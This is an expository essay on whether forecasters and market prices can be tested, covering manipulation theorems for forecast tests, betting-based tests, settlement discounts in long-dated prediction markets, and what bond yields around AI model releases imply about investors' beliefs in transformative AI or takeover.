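An ignorant forecaster can easily pass some tests. Suppose Bob forecasts the chance of rain each day, and Alice checks only whether his average forecast matches the share of rainy days. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a method that needs no knowledge of the weather. Bob keeps a running total of his forecasts minus the number of rainy days. He says 50% on the first day, then 100% whenever the total is below zero and 0% whenever it is above zero. After the first day the total is always a half or minus a half. When it is minus a half, for example, a rainy day leaves it unchanged and a dry day raises it to a half. After a thousand days, his average forecast is within 0.05 percentage points of the share of rainy days.

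A calibration test would catch Bob, because it checks the days he said 100% separately from the days he said 0%. No fixed forecasting rule can guarantee that he passes this test. An opponent who controls the weather and knows Bob's rule can make him fail by making it rain whenever the rule gives a forecast below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that Bob can escape this trap by choosing his forecasts partly at random. The opponent may know Bob's method but not the result of today's draw. If Bob tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%, the opponent can't arrange for rain only on the 49% days. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather but randomises in the right way can come as close as he likes to perfect calibration in the long run, whatever the weather.

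The proof in their 2011 survey treats forecasting as a game in which the opponent chooses the weather, Bob chooses the forecasts, and Bob is penalised for poor calibration. If Bob knew how the opponent picked the weather, he could work out the chance of rain each day, round it to a whole percentage, and end up almost perfectly calibrated. By the minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, a player who may randomise in such a game does just as well choosing first as choosing second. So Bob has some random method that works just as well when he knows nothing about the opponent's plan, and it must therefore work for every possible sequence of weather.

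Calibration is a weak test. If wet and dry days alternate forever, someone who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who calls every day correctly. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) showed that more demanding tests also fail to separate informed from ignorant forecasters when they judge one forecaster alone. Suppose a test reaches its verdict after a fixed number of outcomes and gives anyone who forecasts the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can use a randomized method that has at least a 95% chance of passing on every sequence of results.

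The proof has the same form. The opponent now picks the probabilities that govern the weather, perhaps by lottery. Suppose he tosses a coin and sets the chance of rain at 90% every day if it lands heads and 10% if it lands tails. If Bob knows about the coin but not how it landed, he should say 50% on the first day and, if it rains, 82% on the second. These are the true probabilities for the whole procedure, including the coin toss, so a test that meets the 5% condition must pass him at least 95% of the time. Any lottery over probabilities can be treated this way, so Bob could announce true probabilities whatever lottery the opponent used, as long as he knew which it was. By the minimax theorem, he can do as well without knowing the lottery.

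Keeping the test secret helps Alice only a little. If Bob knows the odds with which she picks among several tests, he can prepare for the mixture as if it were one test. If he doesn't know the odds, he can't be sure of passing, since Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no single method works against every test she might use.

Raising the stakes doesn't help Alice either. Suppose she pays $10,000 for a set of forecasts and charges a $100,000 penalty if they fail. An informed forecaster accepts because his average penalty is at most $5,000. Bob, who is ignorant, accepts too because Sandroni's method gives him the same limit. If Alice raises the penalty to $1 million, the average penalty can reach $50,000, and she may drive away the informed forecaster as well. Olszewski and Sandroni prove more generally that if an informed expert would accept such a contract whatever the true probabilities are,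 so would an ignorant one, even if he judges the contract by its worst case.

Sandroni's theorem requires a deadline. Olszewski and Sandroni removed this requirement for tests that can fail Bob at any time but pass him only if he never fails, and Shmaya (2008) extended the result to tests that may need an infinite record to reach any verdict. Both results assume that Alice sees only the forecasts Bob makes as events unfold. She can learn more by demanding a complete theory at the start, including forecasts for situations that may never arise, such as the chance of rain on Friday if Thursday is dry. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test of such theories that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing forever.

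But "forever" is essential here. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008), the same two authors show that Bob can choose any finite number of periods in advance and very probably avoid failing during them. Seeing the whole theory therefore doesn't help a tester who has only a finite record.

These theorems show that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass Alice's test if she examines one forecaster alone and rules out no probabilities in advance. They don't show that real forecasters cheat in this way, and a forecaster who reasons honestly from evidence doesn't need the method.

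### Comparing two experts

Alice can do much better if she has two forecasters. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test called cross-calibration. For example, Alice collects all the periods in which one forecaster gave a 40% chance that unemployment would rise and the other gave 30%. Unemployment can't have risen in both 40% and 30% of them, so if such disagreements keep occurring, at least one forecaster will fail. An informed forecaster is certain to pass in the long run. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside an informed one will fail for all but a small set (in a technical sense) of possible true probabilities.

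The ignorant forecaster's trick fails when he is tested against someone who knows more. Suppose the opponent tosses a coin every day to decide whether the chance of rain is 90% or 10%. Bob knows only this procedure and says 50% each day, which is correct given what he knows, so he passes when Alice tests him alone. A meteorologist who sees each toss says 90% or 10%. After eight days, the likelihood ratio in her favour will typically be about 20 to 1.

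*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two forecasters is informed, a simple test can identify which one, with any desired reliability, after a fixed number of observations. If neither is informed, Olszewski and Sandroni found that both can independently pass a comparative test. Two ignorant forecasters will almost never both pass a stricter version of Feinberg and Stewart's test, but some informed forecasters fail it too.

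Nobody knows whether Ruth or Daniel is informed in this sense, and both may be ignorant. Their disagreement also can't be repeated, because there is only one takeover question. Comparing their forecasts after a century without a takeover would again give the ratio of 1.25.

Barreras and Riascos (2019), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, propose a contract that they say works with a single observation. It pays each expert according to how much better their Brier score is than the rival's, plus a small bonus. If a full point of Brier penalty is worth $1,000 and the bonus is $30, an informed expert expects at least $30, because the Brier score is proper.

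In their model, an ignorant expert has several probabilities in mind, doesn't know how to weigh them, and judges the contract by its worst case. Suppose she thinks the chance of a takeover might be 1% or 39%. Her safest report is 20%, which is off by 19 percentage points either way. If her rival knows the truth, she expects to lose $1,000 × 0.19², or $36.10, which is more than the bonus, so she refuses the contract.

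The contract thus screens out people who know they are ignorant and fear that their rival isn't. Ruth and Daniel both sign because they are confident in their numbers, and by the Brier formula each expects to gain $1,000 × (0.20 − 0.001)², about $39.60, on top of the bonus. The neighbour who trusts house number 8 would sign for the same reason.

### Restricting the theories and the computing power

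Alice can also limit what Bob may say. Suppose she knows that a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and she requires Bob to name one of the two figures before ten tosses. She passes "90%" if at least six tosses land heads and "10%" if at most four do. An informed Bob will almost certainly pass, while an ignorant one has to guess. However he randomises, his chance of passing is at most about a half for one of the two possible coins. The restriction works because Bob cannot announce a mixture of the two possibilities, as he did in Sandroni's proof.

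Restrictions that allow mixtures don't help when the data are finite. For instance, Alice might accept only theories on which the order of the results doesn't matter, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) confirms that an ignorant forecaster can still pass any such test, but it also constructs a test that he can't be sure of passing if the data never end.

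In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni suggest excluding theories whose forecasts stay too close to 50%. A forecaster then passes only if the results are, for example, at least 20 times as likely under the forecasts as they would be if every event had a 50% chance. With enough events, an informed forecaster whose theory is allowed will usually pass, and an ignorant one can't be sure of passing. But the restriction fails an expert who correctly puts every event near 50%. The test is also useless for a single event, because even a correct forecast of 100% makes the result only twice as likely as a 50% forecast does.

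*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) gives Alice initial probabilities for the various ways the world might work. A test based on likelihoods can then separate informed from ignorant experts with high probability, by her own estimate. It also fails some informed experts in cases where Alice would quickly have learned the true probabilities by herself. Ruth and Daniel disagree about precisely these initial probabilities in the case of a takeover.

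Another limit on faking is the computation it would take. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a test in which a sequence of yes-or-no results can spell out a large number followed by its prime factors. A forecaster fails if the correct factors appear and he had given them less than a 5% chance once the number was known. An informed forecaster fails less than 5% of the time, because he fails only when an event he correctly gave less than a 5% chance happens. To be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster would have to give at least a 5% chance to the correct factors of every number. Anyone could then factor a number by drawing repeatedly from his forecasts, since about one draw in 20 would be right.

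Computer scientists believe that factoring large numbers is too hard for ordinary computers, and much commercial cryptography depends on this. Fortnow and Vohra also give a test that would take even more computing power to fake. So Sandroni's ignorant forecaster may exist in theory but be impossible to build. But Fortnow and Vohra's tests need long sequences with a special structure, and ordinary calibration is much easier to fake.

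### Betting at the forecaster's own odds

In *Testing by betting*, Shafer (2021) describes one procedure in which bets do test forecasts. It treats a forecaster's probabilities as offers to sell tickets at the prices they imply. A critic starts with $1, buys whatever tickets she likes before each outcome, and never risks more than she has accumulated. The factor by which she multiplies her money measures the evidence against the forecaster. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

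Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain every day, and a critic thinks 50% is closer. The critic starts with $1. Each day she spends half her money on tickets that cost 70 cents and pay $1 if it rains, and the other half on tickets that cost 30 cents and pay $1 if it stays dry. A rainy day multiplies her money by 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67, so one of each multiplies it by about 1.19. If 40 of the next 80 days are rainy, she ends with about $1,070. If 56 are rainy, as the forecaster expected, she ends with less than a cent.

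Each factor is the probability the critic's bet implies for what happened, divided by the forecaster's probability for it, so her winnings are a likelihood ratio. A large total is hard to reach by luck if the forecaster's prices are right. Every ticket is then worth on average what it costs, so her money always averages $1. Her chance of reaching $1,000 is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, because a higher chance would push the average above $1. In his comments on Shafer's paper, the statistician Peter Grunwald points out that this limit holds over time even as critics multiply scores from several studies with different alternatives.

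The bets can concern different kinds of events. Shafer's forecaster may decide on a whim to predict rainfall one day and the temperature at ten o'clock the next, and the critic multiplies the factors from the bets. The critic therefore doesn't need to sort events into a reference class, but a large product discredits the series of forecasts without showing which of them were wrong.

This procedure doesn't depend on anyone's conviction. The critic can stake so little that she doesn't care about losing it, or use play money, because she is "betting merely to make a point". She can choose her bets on a hunch, as long as she declares them before the outcome. The forecaster only has to state his probabilities, so how much he values a dollar, his other assets and his taste for gambling don't affect the result.

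A critic's failure to get rich proves less than her success would, since she may have bet badly. An ignorant forecaster who knows her betting plan can also defeat it. Suppose she buys rain tickets when they are cheap and sells them when they are expensive, and the number changes smoothly with the price. At some price in between she does neither, and if he quotes that price every day, she never wins. If she would buy at any price, he can quote 100%, at which a rain ticket can't make a profit. If her plan jumps straight from buying to selling, he has to choose randomly between prices on either side of the jump, as Foster and Vohra's forecaster does. He can't do any of this against a critic who bases her bets on information he lacks.

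To test Ruth's 20% this way, Daniel would bet against it at her odds instead of asking her to put money on it. But the ceiling on a single likelihood ratio also limits his winnings. At Ruth's odds, he can get back at most $5 for each dollar he stakes, so the one outcome can never provide what Shafer would call conclusive evidence against her number.

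## What long-dated market prices show

A bet between Ruth and Daniel involves only two opinions, but anyone who disagrees with a market price can trade against it. People therefore often trust a market's price more than any one person's forecast, and news reports now quote such prices as probabilities. Treating prices as probabilities works well for an election next week, but much less well for events that may be years away, such as an AI takeover or the arrival of transformative AI.

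### How an event contract works

An event contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Each "yes" has a matching "no" that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. The two largest platforms are Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* included a contract on whether the AI company would go public at a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. A "yes" cost 68.3 cents and a "no" cost 37.3 cents. Buying a "no" at 37.3 cents amounts to selling a "yes" at 62.7 cents, and the site displayed the midpoint of the two "yes" prices, 65.5%.

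As with Ruth's ticket, anyone whose credence is above the price expects to gain by buying a "yes", and anyone whose credence is below it expects to gain by buying a "no". Each purchase moves the price towards the buyer's opinion, and the price settles where buying on the two sides balances.

Market prices can predict election results very well. Maresca (2026) reviews the record of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, over the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* The exchange's prices were closer to the result than 74% of 964 polls, and its election-eve prices missed by an average of 1.33 percentage points.

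However, the price need not match any trader's credence. The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz showed that if each doubling of wealth is worth the same to every trader, the price equals the average of their credences, weighted by how much money each has. If Ruth puts the chance of an AI takeover at 20% and brings $10,000 to the market, while Daniel puts it at 0.1% and brings $90,000, the price is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 2.1%. If they swap the amounts they bring but keep the same credences, the price is about 18%. With other attitudes to risk, the price is an even worse guide to the average opinion, as the economist Charles Manski pointed out.

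Trading does keep prices coherent. Polymarket immediately pays a dollar for a "yes" share and a "no" share from the same market. If the pair cost 95 cents, traders would buy and redeem pairs for a profit until the two prices again added up to about a dollar.

### An impossible event at four cents

In 2025, Polymarket ran a market called "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" For months, a "no" share cost about 96 cents, which would ordinarily imply a 4% chance that he would.

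Eric Neyman wrote about the market soon after it opened, when a "yes" cost about 3 cents. He had a simple explanation for why nobody corrected the price. To push "yes" down to 1 cent, a trader would have had to lock up more than $1 million until the end of the year for a return of about 1%, less than government bonds paid.

He found it harder to explain why anyone would buy a "yes". A friend who trades on Polymarket suggested that the buyers were betting on how much other traders would later value having cash. Suppose one trader buys a "yes" for 3 cents and another buys the "no" for 97. In November, the second trader wants to buy a contract on the New York mayoral election that is selling for 70 cents and that she thinks is worth 85. Her money is tied up in the "no", so she sells it for 95 cents, at a 2-cent loss. The "yes" is now worth 5 cents, and the first trader can sell it at a profit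 although nobody's religious beliefs have changed.

Neyman's precedent came from the 2024 presidential election. In late October, a contract on Kamala Harris winning a safe Republican state such as Kentucky cost about 0.3 cents. On election day, people who had bet against her there wanted cash for other bets, and the price rose to about 1.5 cents. Anyone who had bought in October could then sell for about five times what they paid, though her chances in Kentucky had not improved.

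Some buyers of "yes" on Christ's return may have been joking, hoping the market would be settled wrongly, or collecting the rewards Polymarket pays for posting offers. But the interest that traders give up while their money is tied up is enough to explain why they didn't bet more against these buyers. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that people put about $3.3 million into the market over the year. Those who bet on "no" earned roughly what a slightly risky bond would have paid.

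### Measuring the settlement discount

The amount by which a price falls below the probability of payment, because the money is locked up until settlement, is the settlement discount. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, express it as a formula:

price = probability of payment × D(t)

Here *t* is the time until the winner can collect, and D(t) is today's value of a dollar guaranteed to be paid then. If traders require a 4% annual return, D is about 0.96 with a year to go, so a contract that is certain to pay a dollar costs about 96 cents.

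A price of 96 cents could reflect a certain dollar discounted for the wait, or a 96% chance of a dollar with no discount. Gebele and Matthes tried to separate the two by studying near-certain Polymarket contracts, in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row and had not later reversed sharply. For each length of time to settlement, they took the highest prices, assuming that these belonged to the most certain events, and treated the gap between those prices and a dollar as the discount. The average required return was 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9% a year, depending on which of three definitions of "highest" they used.

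They then checked how much of the error in long-dated prices the discount could explain. Among contracts at 90 cents or more, the gap between price and outcome grew by about 1.7 cents for every additional 100 days to settlement. Dividing each price by D(t) reduced this growth by 48%, 60% or 88%, depending on the definition. When they estimated the discount from one group of events and applied it to another, the reductions were slightly larger, at 56% to 93%.

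The true share may be lower. If distant events that look certain are slightly less certain than near ones, the method treats that doubt as part of the discount, as Gebele and Matthes acknowledge. Excluding the contracts that later reversed also removes the cases in which traders were right to pay less than a dollar, so the remaining contracts look more underpriced than they were. The adjustment improved the overall Brier score by less than 1% at every horizon, because most of that score reflects real uncertainty about the events.

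A platform can shrink the discount by releasing some of the money early. Suppose a market covers five candidates and a trader holds "no" on four of them. At most one of the four can win, so she is certain to collect at least $3. On some Polymarket events, she can immediately exchange the four contracts for $3 and a "yes" on the fifth candidate. A discount of 4 cents on one contract is then spread across the four, at about 1 cent each. This doesn't work for a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI will take control of the world, because nobody can be sure of any money before the answer is known.

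Platforms can also pay interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025 with 4% a year on selected long-dated markets. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts stay closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, but the platforms differ in many other ways, so interest may not explain the difference. Interest also solves only part of the problem. A trader who would otherwise own shares may want more than 4%, and the platforms pay interest on a position's current value instead of its cost. Someone who pays $500 for contracts that fall to $250 earns interest on $250.

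No contract that has paid interest from the start has yet run for several years, so Maresca simulated long-dated markets with language models as traders. He ran the same markets with settlement in four days or two years, with and without interest, and knew the true probability of each event. The two-year wait added 0.72 percentage points of bias, far less than the roughly 6 points that theory predicted or the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found in real markets. Interest removed about 83% of the wait's effect on accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders invested from 17% to 62%. The models may be more patient and consistent than human traders, so the small size of the bias is weaker evidence than the benefit of interest.

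### What a calibration slope means

A price can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to locked-up money. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts to compare prices with what happened. He summarised each group of trades with a calibration slope, which is *b* in the equation

ln(actual odds) = a + b × ln(odds implied by the price)

The term *a* allows for a general lean towards "yes" or "no". When *a* is zero, the actual odds are the odds implied by the price raised to the power *b*, so with a slope *b* of 1, contracts at 70 cents pay out 70% of the time. With a slope above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, so likely events are more likely than their prices imply and unlikely events are less likely. With a slope below 1, prices are too far from 50 cents.

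On Kalshi, the average slope over all subjects and trade sizes rose from 0.99 in the last hour before settlement to 1.32 for trades more than a month ahead. At a slope of 1.32, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 75%, and 10 cents to about 5%. The slopes differ greatly between subjects.

| Subject | Slope in the last hour | Slope one to two days ahead | Slope more than a month ahead |
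|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The settlement discount can't explain most of this. If traders require 5% a year, a contract with a 75% chance of paying $1 in three months should cost about 74 cents, but the slope of 1.32 implies a price of about 70 cents. Political prices are also too close to 50 cents in the last hour, when the discount is almost zero. Le estimates that about half of the variation in slopes is noise, though the error in political markets appears on both platforms.

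Le's data don't show whether the political slope of 1.73 would apply to a contract on AI takeover. If it did, a price of 10 cents would imply a real chance of about 2%. But his longest category begins at one month and his data cover only a few years, so they contain nothing like a contract for 2050. He also left out prices below 5 cents and above 95, and Daniel's 0.1% would fall in that excluded range. The slope describes contracts in general, so applying it also raises the reference class problem, because a takeover contract may not behave like a contract on a Senate race.

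### A contract nine years away

Maresca gives an example of how a long wait discourages trading. A trader sees a contract at 50 cents and believes the event has a 60% chance. She expects to gain 10 cents whether the contract settles tomorrow or in five years. But over five years, 50 cents in a bond that pays 4% grows to nearly 61 cents without any risk, so she doesn't buy the contract, and the price doesn't reflect her information.

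The same reasoning shows how high the price of an impossible event can stay. Suppose traders require a return of 5% a year and the contract settles in nine years. A "no" is certain to pay a dollar, but a dollar in nine years is worth 1 / 1.05⁹, or about 64 cents, today. These traders won't pay more than that for a "no", so "yes" can stay as high as about 36 cents without giving them a reason to correct it. If the platform pays 4% a year on the position's value, the price of "no" has to grow by only 1% a year, and the limit for "yes" falls to about 9 cents.

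| Time to settlement | Highest stable "yes" price for an impossible event, no interest | The same, if the platform pays 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4 cents | 0.1 cents |
| 1 year | 4.8 cents | 1.0 cent |
| 5 years | 21.6 cents | 4.9 cents |
| 9 years | 35.5 cents | 8.6 cents |
| 24 years | 69.0 cents | 21.2 cents |
| 74 years | 97.3 cents | 52.1 cents |

These are upper limits. The price could be much lower if sellers of "yes" minded less about tying up their money, or if nobody wanted to buy "yes". But if the market pays no interest on the money staked, a price of 90 cents for a takeover by 2100 would not show that anyone expected one.

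Possible events have a similar range of prices at which nobody wants to trade, which Page and Clemen called a no-trade region. Suppose Ruth gives a takeover within nine years a 20% chance, requires a return of 5% a year, and would be paid only at the end. A dollar paid in nine years is worth 64.5 cents to her now, so a "yes" is worth about 13 cents and a "no" about 52. She will buy "yes" below 13 cents and "no" only if "yes" costs more than 48. Daniel, who requires the same return but gives the takeover a 0.1% chance, will buy "yes" only if it is almost free and "no" only if "yes" costs more than about 36 cents. At 25 cents, neither has a reason to trade, although Ruth thinks the takeover is 200 times as likely as Daniel does.

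When an event is unlikely, correcting a price that is too high also takes more money than correcting one that is too low. A model by the economist Werner Antweiler, summarised by Maresca, starts from the fact that a "yes" at 20 cents ties up 20 cents and the matching "no" ties up 80. If the true chance is 20% and the price is 18 cents, buying "yes" promises an 11% gain. If the price is 22 cents, buying "no" promises under 3%. When the wait is long, traders who would push the price up buy and those who would push it down stay out, so prices make unlikely events look more likely than they are.

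For human extinction, the price doesn't provide even this much information. This is the most extreme case of state-dependent utility, because a "yes" pays only when nobody is left to spend the money, so even someone certain of extinction would pay nothing for it. A "no", like a government bond, pays in every future that has people in it. Compared with the bond, it is as safe as a bet against Christ's return. The price of "yes" could therefore be anywhere from zero to 36 cents, whether traders thought the chance of extinction within nine years was 0.1% or 90%.

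A contract on artificial general intelligence could pay out while people still had a use for money, but its price would depend heavily on how the contract defined the term. The main Metaculus question, which has over 1,900 participants and no money at stake, requires one system to pass an adversarial Turing test, meet a set of knowledge benchmarks and show general robotic ability. An AI that transformed office work worldwide but couldn't control a robot would not count.

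### Interest rates as a forecast

Fear of extinction lowers the value of a bond as much as the value of a "no", so comparing the two can't reveal that fear, but the bond's price could. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this idea to infer from interest rates what investors expect of AI. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that market prices already reflect the available information.

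People lend money because they expect to want it later. If they expect AI to make them much richer, an extra dollar in the future will matter less to them, so they save less and borrow more now. If they expect AI to kill them, they also have less reason to save. Either way, lenders demand a higher interest rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard result in economics, the Ramsey rule. With a term for the risk of death, it is approximately

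r = ρ + m + γ × g

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is impatience (the rate at which people prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later), *m* is the yearly chance of death, and *g* is the growth of consumption. The number γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When γ = 1, each doubling of consumption is worth the same.

Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and the chance of death is negligible. With ordinary growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues define aligned transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. Growth that fast would push the rate above 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but the chance of extinction were 10% a year, the rate would be about 13%.

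Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were far below such figures when they wrote. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly underestimating it. Bonds have advantages as evidence because their markets are enormous, nobody has to define AGI to settle them, and a trader who expects rates to rise can profit as soon as other investors agree, without waiting for AI to arrive. Share prices would be harder to interpret because rapid growth might raise profits, but higher interest rates reduce the present value of those profits, and extinction would wipe them out.

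To support the link between growth and rates, Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with later economic growth over 10, 15 and 20 years. Higher real yields tended to precede faster growth. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation and that the observations overlap. They found similar results in three decades of professional forecasts covering 89 countries. None of these countries was expected to grow 30% a year, so applying the relationship to transformative AI extrapolates far beyond the data.

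Even if the theory is exactly right, moderate credences would have only a small effect on long-term rates. Suppose investors collectively assigned Ruth's 20% probability to a future in which, 30 years from now, a dollar is worthless to them because they are either dead or so rich that money no longer matters. A 30-year bond would sell for 20% less, which would raise its yield by only about three-quarters of a percentage point a year. Daniel's 0.1% would raise it by about 0.003 points. Inflation fears, government borrowing and central banks can each move long-term yields by three-quarters of a point, so a low rate is good evidence against a widespread belief that AI will transform the world within a decade, but weak evidence against a belief as uncertain as Ruth's.

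### Could AI lower interest rates?

The formula assumes that richer people have less use for an extra dollar. Nicholas Decker objects, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), that growth can bring better goods, not just more of the same ones. Someone who expects to be able to buy a treatment in 2045 that adds twenty years of healthy life might save more for it, which would push rates down. One reply in the forum discussion *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* grants that this weakens the inference but points out that new goods have historically only slowed the fall in the value of extra spending. On that view, low rates remain evidence that most investors don't expect transformative AI soon, though weaker evidence than the formula implies.

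The formula also treats everyone as a single average person, but AI may enrich some people at the expense of others. In Maresca's model, the basis for Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises economic growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets. Those who set the price of safe bonds miss out and may also lose their wages, so they want to save. The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) presents a model in which a race to build up wealth before AI arrives pushes rates up instead. An investor who fully expects transformative AI could therefore foresee higher or lower rates, depending on who ends up owning it.

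People who fear extinction might still save for the futures in which they survive, but the formula already allows for this because it multiplies the value of savings by the chance of surviving to use them. The objection that they would keep saving succeeds only if people ignore the danger altogether when they save, which they may well do. In that case, bond prices would not reflect the risk of extinction, but for a different reason.

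### Bond yields when new models come out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US government bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Andrews and Farboodi extended the work in 2026 to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, covering models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Ramsey rule implies that yields should rise if new models make investors expect faster growth or extinction. Instead, yields fell, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release.

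Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates in each calendar year as the real releases. For the three weeks on either side of a release, random dates rarely produced as large a fall in yields at maturities of five years or more. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, a result this extreme would arise by chance about 4% of the time. For six weeks on either side, the probability was 13%, too high for most researchers to treat the result as a finding. More than half of the releases came in 2025, so the longer windows overlap heavily.

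Andrews and Farboodi split the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where it moved earlier. After correction, the chance of a result that extreme was under 1% for the shorter windows. Yields did not change reliably in either direction around the 13 releases where the forecast moved later, though such bad news should have raised them. The news may not really have been bad. Another Metaculus question asked whether AI with human-level intelligence would exist by 2040, and its probability rose by an average of 1.3 points around the 17 releases and 0.5 points around the 13.

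In the simplest model, where one representative person owns everything, each release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme event (extinction or the end of scarcity) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly risk. Both totals are hard to believe. The yearly chance could have fallen by 2.93 points only if it was at least 2.93% in November 2022, which would amount to about 59% over 30 years. That is far above what the sceptics in any survey would accept and above what most worried experts would say.

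Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether the extreme events alone could explain the fall. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day are equally worthless to investors if there are no people left, or if nobody needs money. A change in the chance of such a future therefore moves both prices in the same proportion, without changing their ratio. But the ratio changed around releases, especially for long maturities, so at least part of the movement came from beliefs about futures in which money still matters.

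Economists have proposed several competing explanations for that part. Maresca suggests that AI news shifts wealth away from the people who buy safe bonds. Ricardo Caballero suggests that it enriches households that save much of what they gain, and that some of their savings go into bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose that faster growth would help the American government pay its debts, so good news about AI makes its bonds safer. If so, the cost of insurance against an American default should also have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change. In all three accounts, yields fall because investors expect AI to do well, whereas in the simplest model the same fall means that investors are more pessimistic about growth or see a smaller chance of an extreme event.

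In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren separated AI model releases by whether the developer published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. Bond yields fell after closed releases and rose after open ones. Open models may spread the gains more widely, which would fit the view that bond prices respond to who benefits from AI. But splitting a few dozen releases into smaller groups also makes chance patterns more likely.

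Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their evidence supports this moderately well, at least if "transformative" means having a large effect on the economy, but it doesn't give a probability. It also weakens the earlier inference from low rates, because if good news about AI lowers yields, low yields are compatible with a strong belief in AI.

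### Changes and short horizons

A change in a price is often easier to interpret than its level. The settlement discount on a given contract barely changes in a week, so if a "yes" for 2035 jumps from 40 to 60 cents overnight, traders have probably learned something about the event. The price may also have jumped because traders needed cash, as they did on election day in 2024. A market on something impossible with the same settlement date would help to distinguish these explanations. Neyman suggested a market called "This Market Will Resolve No At The End Of 2025", whose price would depend only on how much traders valued their cash. If both prices jumped together, the cause would be a change in the value of cash.

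Slow price changes are harder to interpret. The limit for an impossible event is 35.5 cents with nine years to go and 32.3 cents a year later, so a contract priced at the limit would lose about 3 cents without any news about the event. A steady price doesn't reliably show that opinions haven't changed, either. If Ruth's credence in a takeover within nine years rose from 20% to 30%, she would buy "yes" only below about 19 cents, so a price of 25 cents would still give her no reason to trade.

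Bond yields are most informative over short windows for a similar reason. Over decades they reflect everything that affects saving and borrowing, but much of that stays the same in the days around a surprise. To show that yields responded to AI news, Andrews and Farboodi did not need to know why yields were at 4% or 2% beforehand.

Prices come closest to probabilities for events that settle within weeks. If an impossible event is a month away, traders can profit by betting against it whenever its price is above about 0.4 cents, and for most of the subjects Le covers, the slopes are near 1 in the last day or two. Politics is the main exception, and its prices need correcting even then. Contracts on whether a model will pass a particular benchmark by March, or whether a government will pass a particular law on AI by the summer, can therefore give Ruth and Daniel useful numbers that they can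 check within months. They would still have to decide what a passed benchmark implies about a takeover, since no trader is paid for getting that right.

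## What public wagers on single events have shown

Few traders will tie up money for nine years, but some people have publicly bet on distant events under their own names. Their stakes are usually small, and many of them bet to make a point. These wagers are the closest to what Daniel is asking of Ruth. Several have now ended.

### The price of five metals

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass starvation, bet the economist Julian Simon that raw materials would become scarcer. Ehrlich chose equal dollar amounts of chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. In 1990 the loser would pay the winner the change in the metals' total price, after inflation. All five prices fell, so Ehrlich paid.

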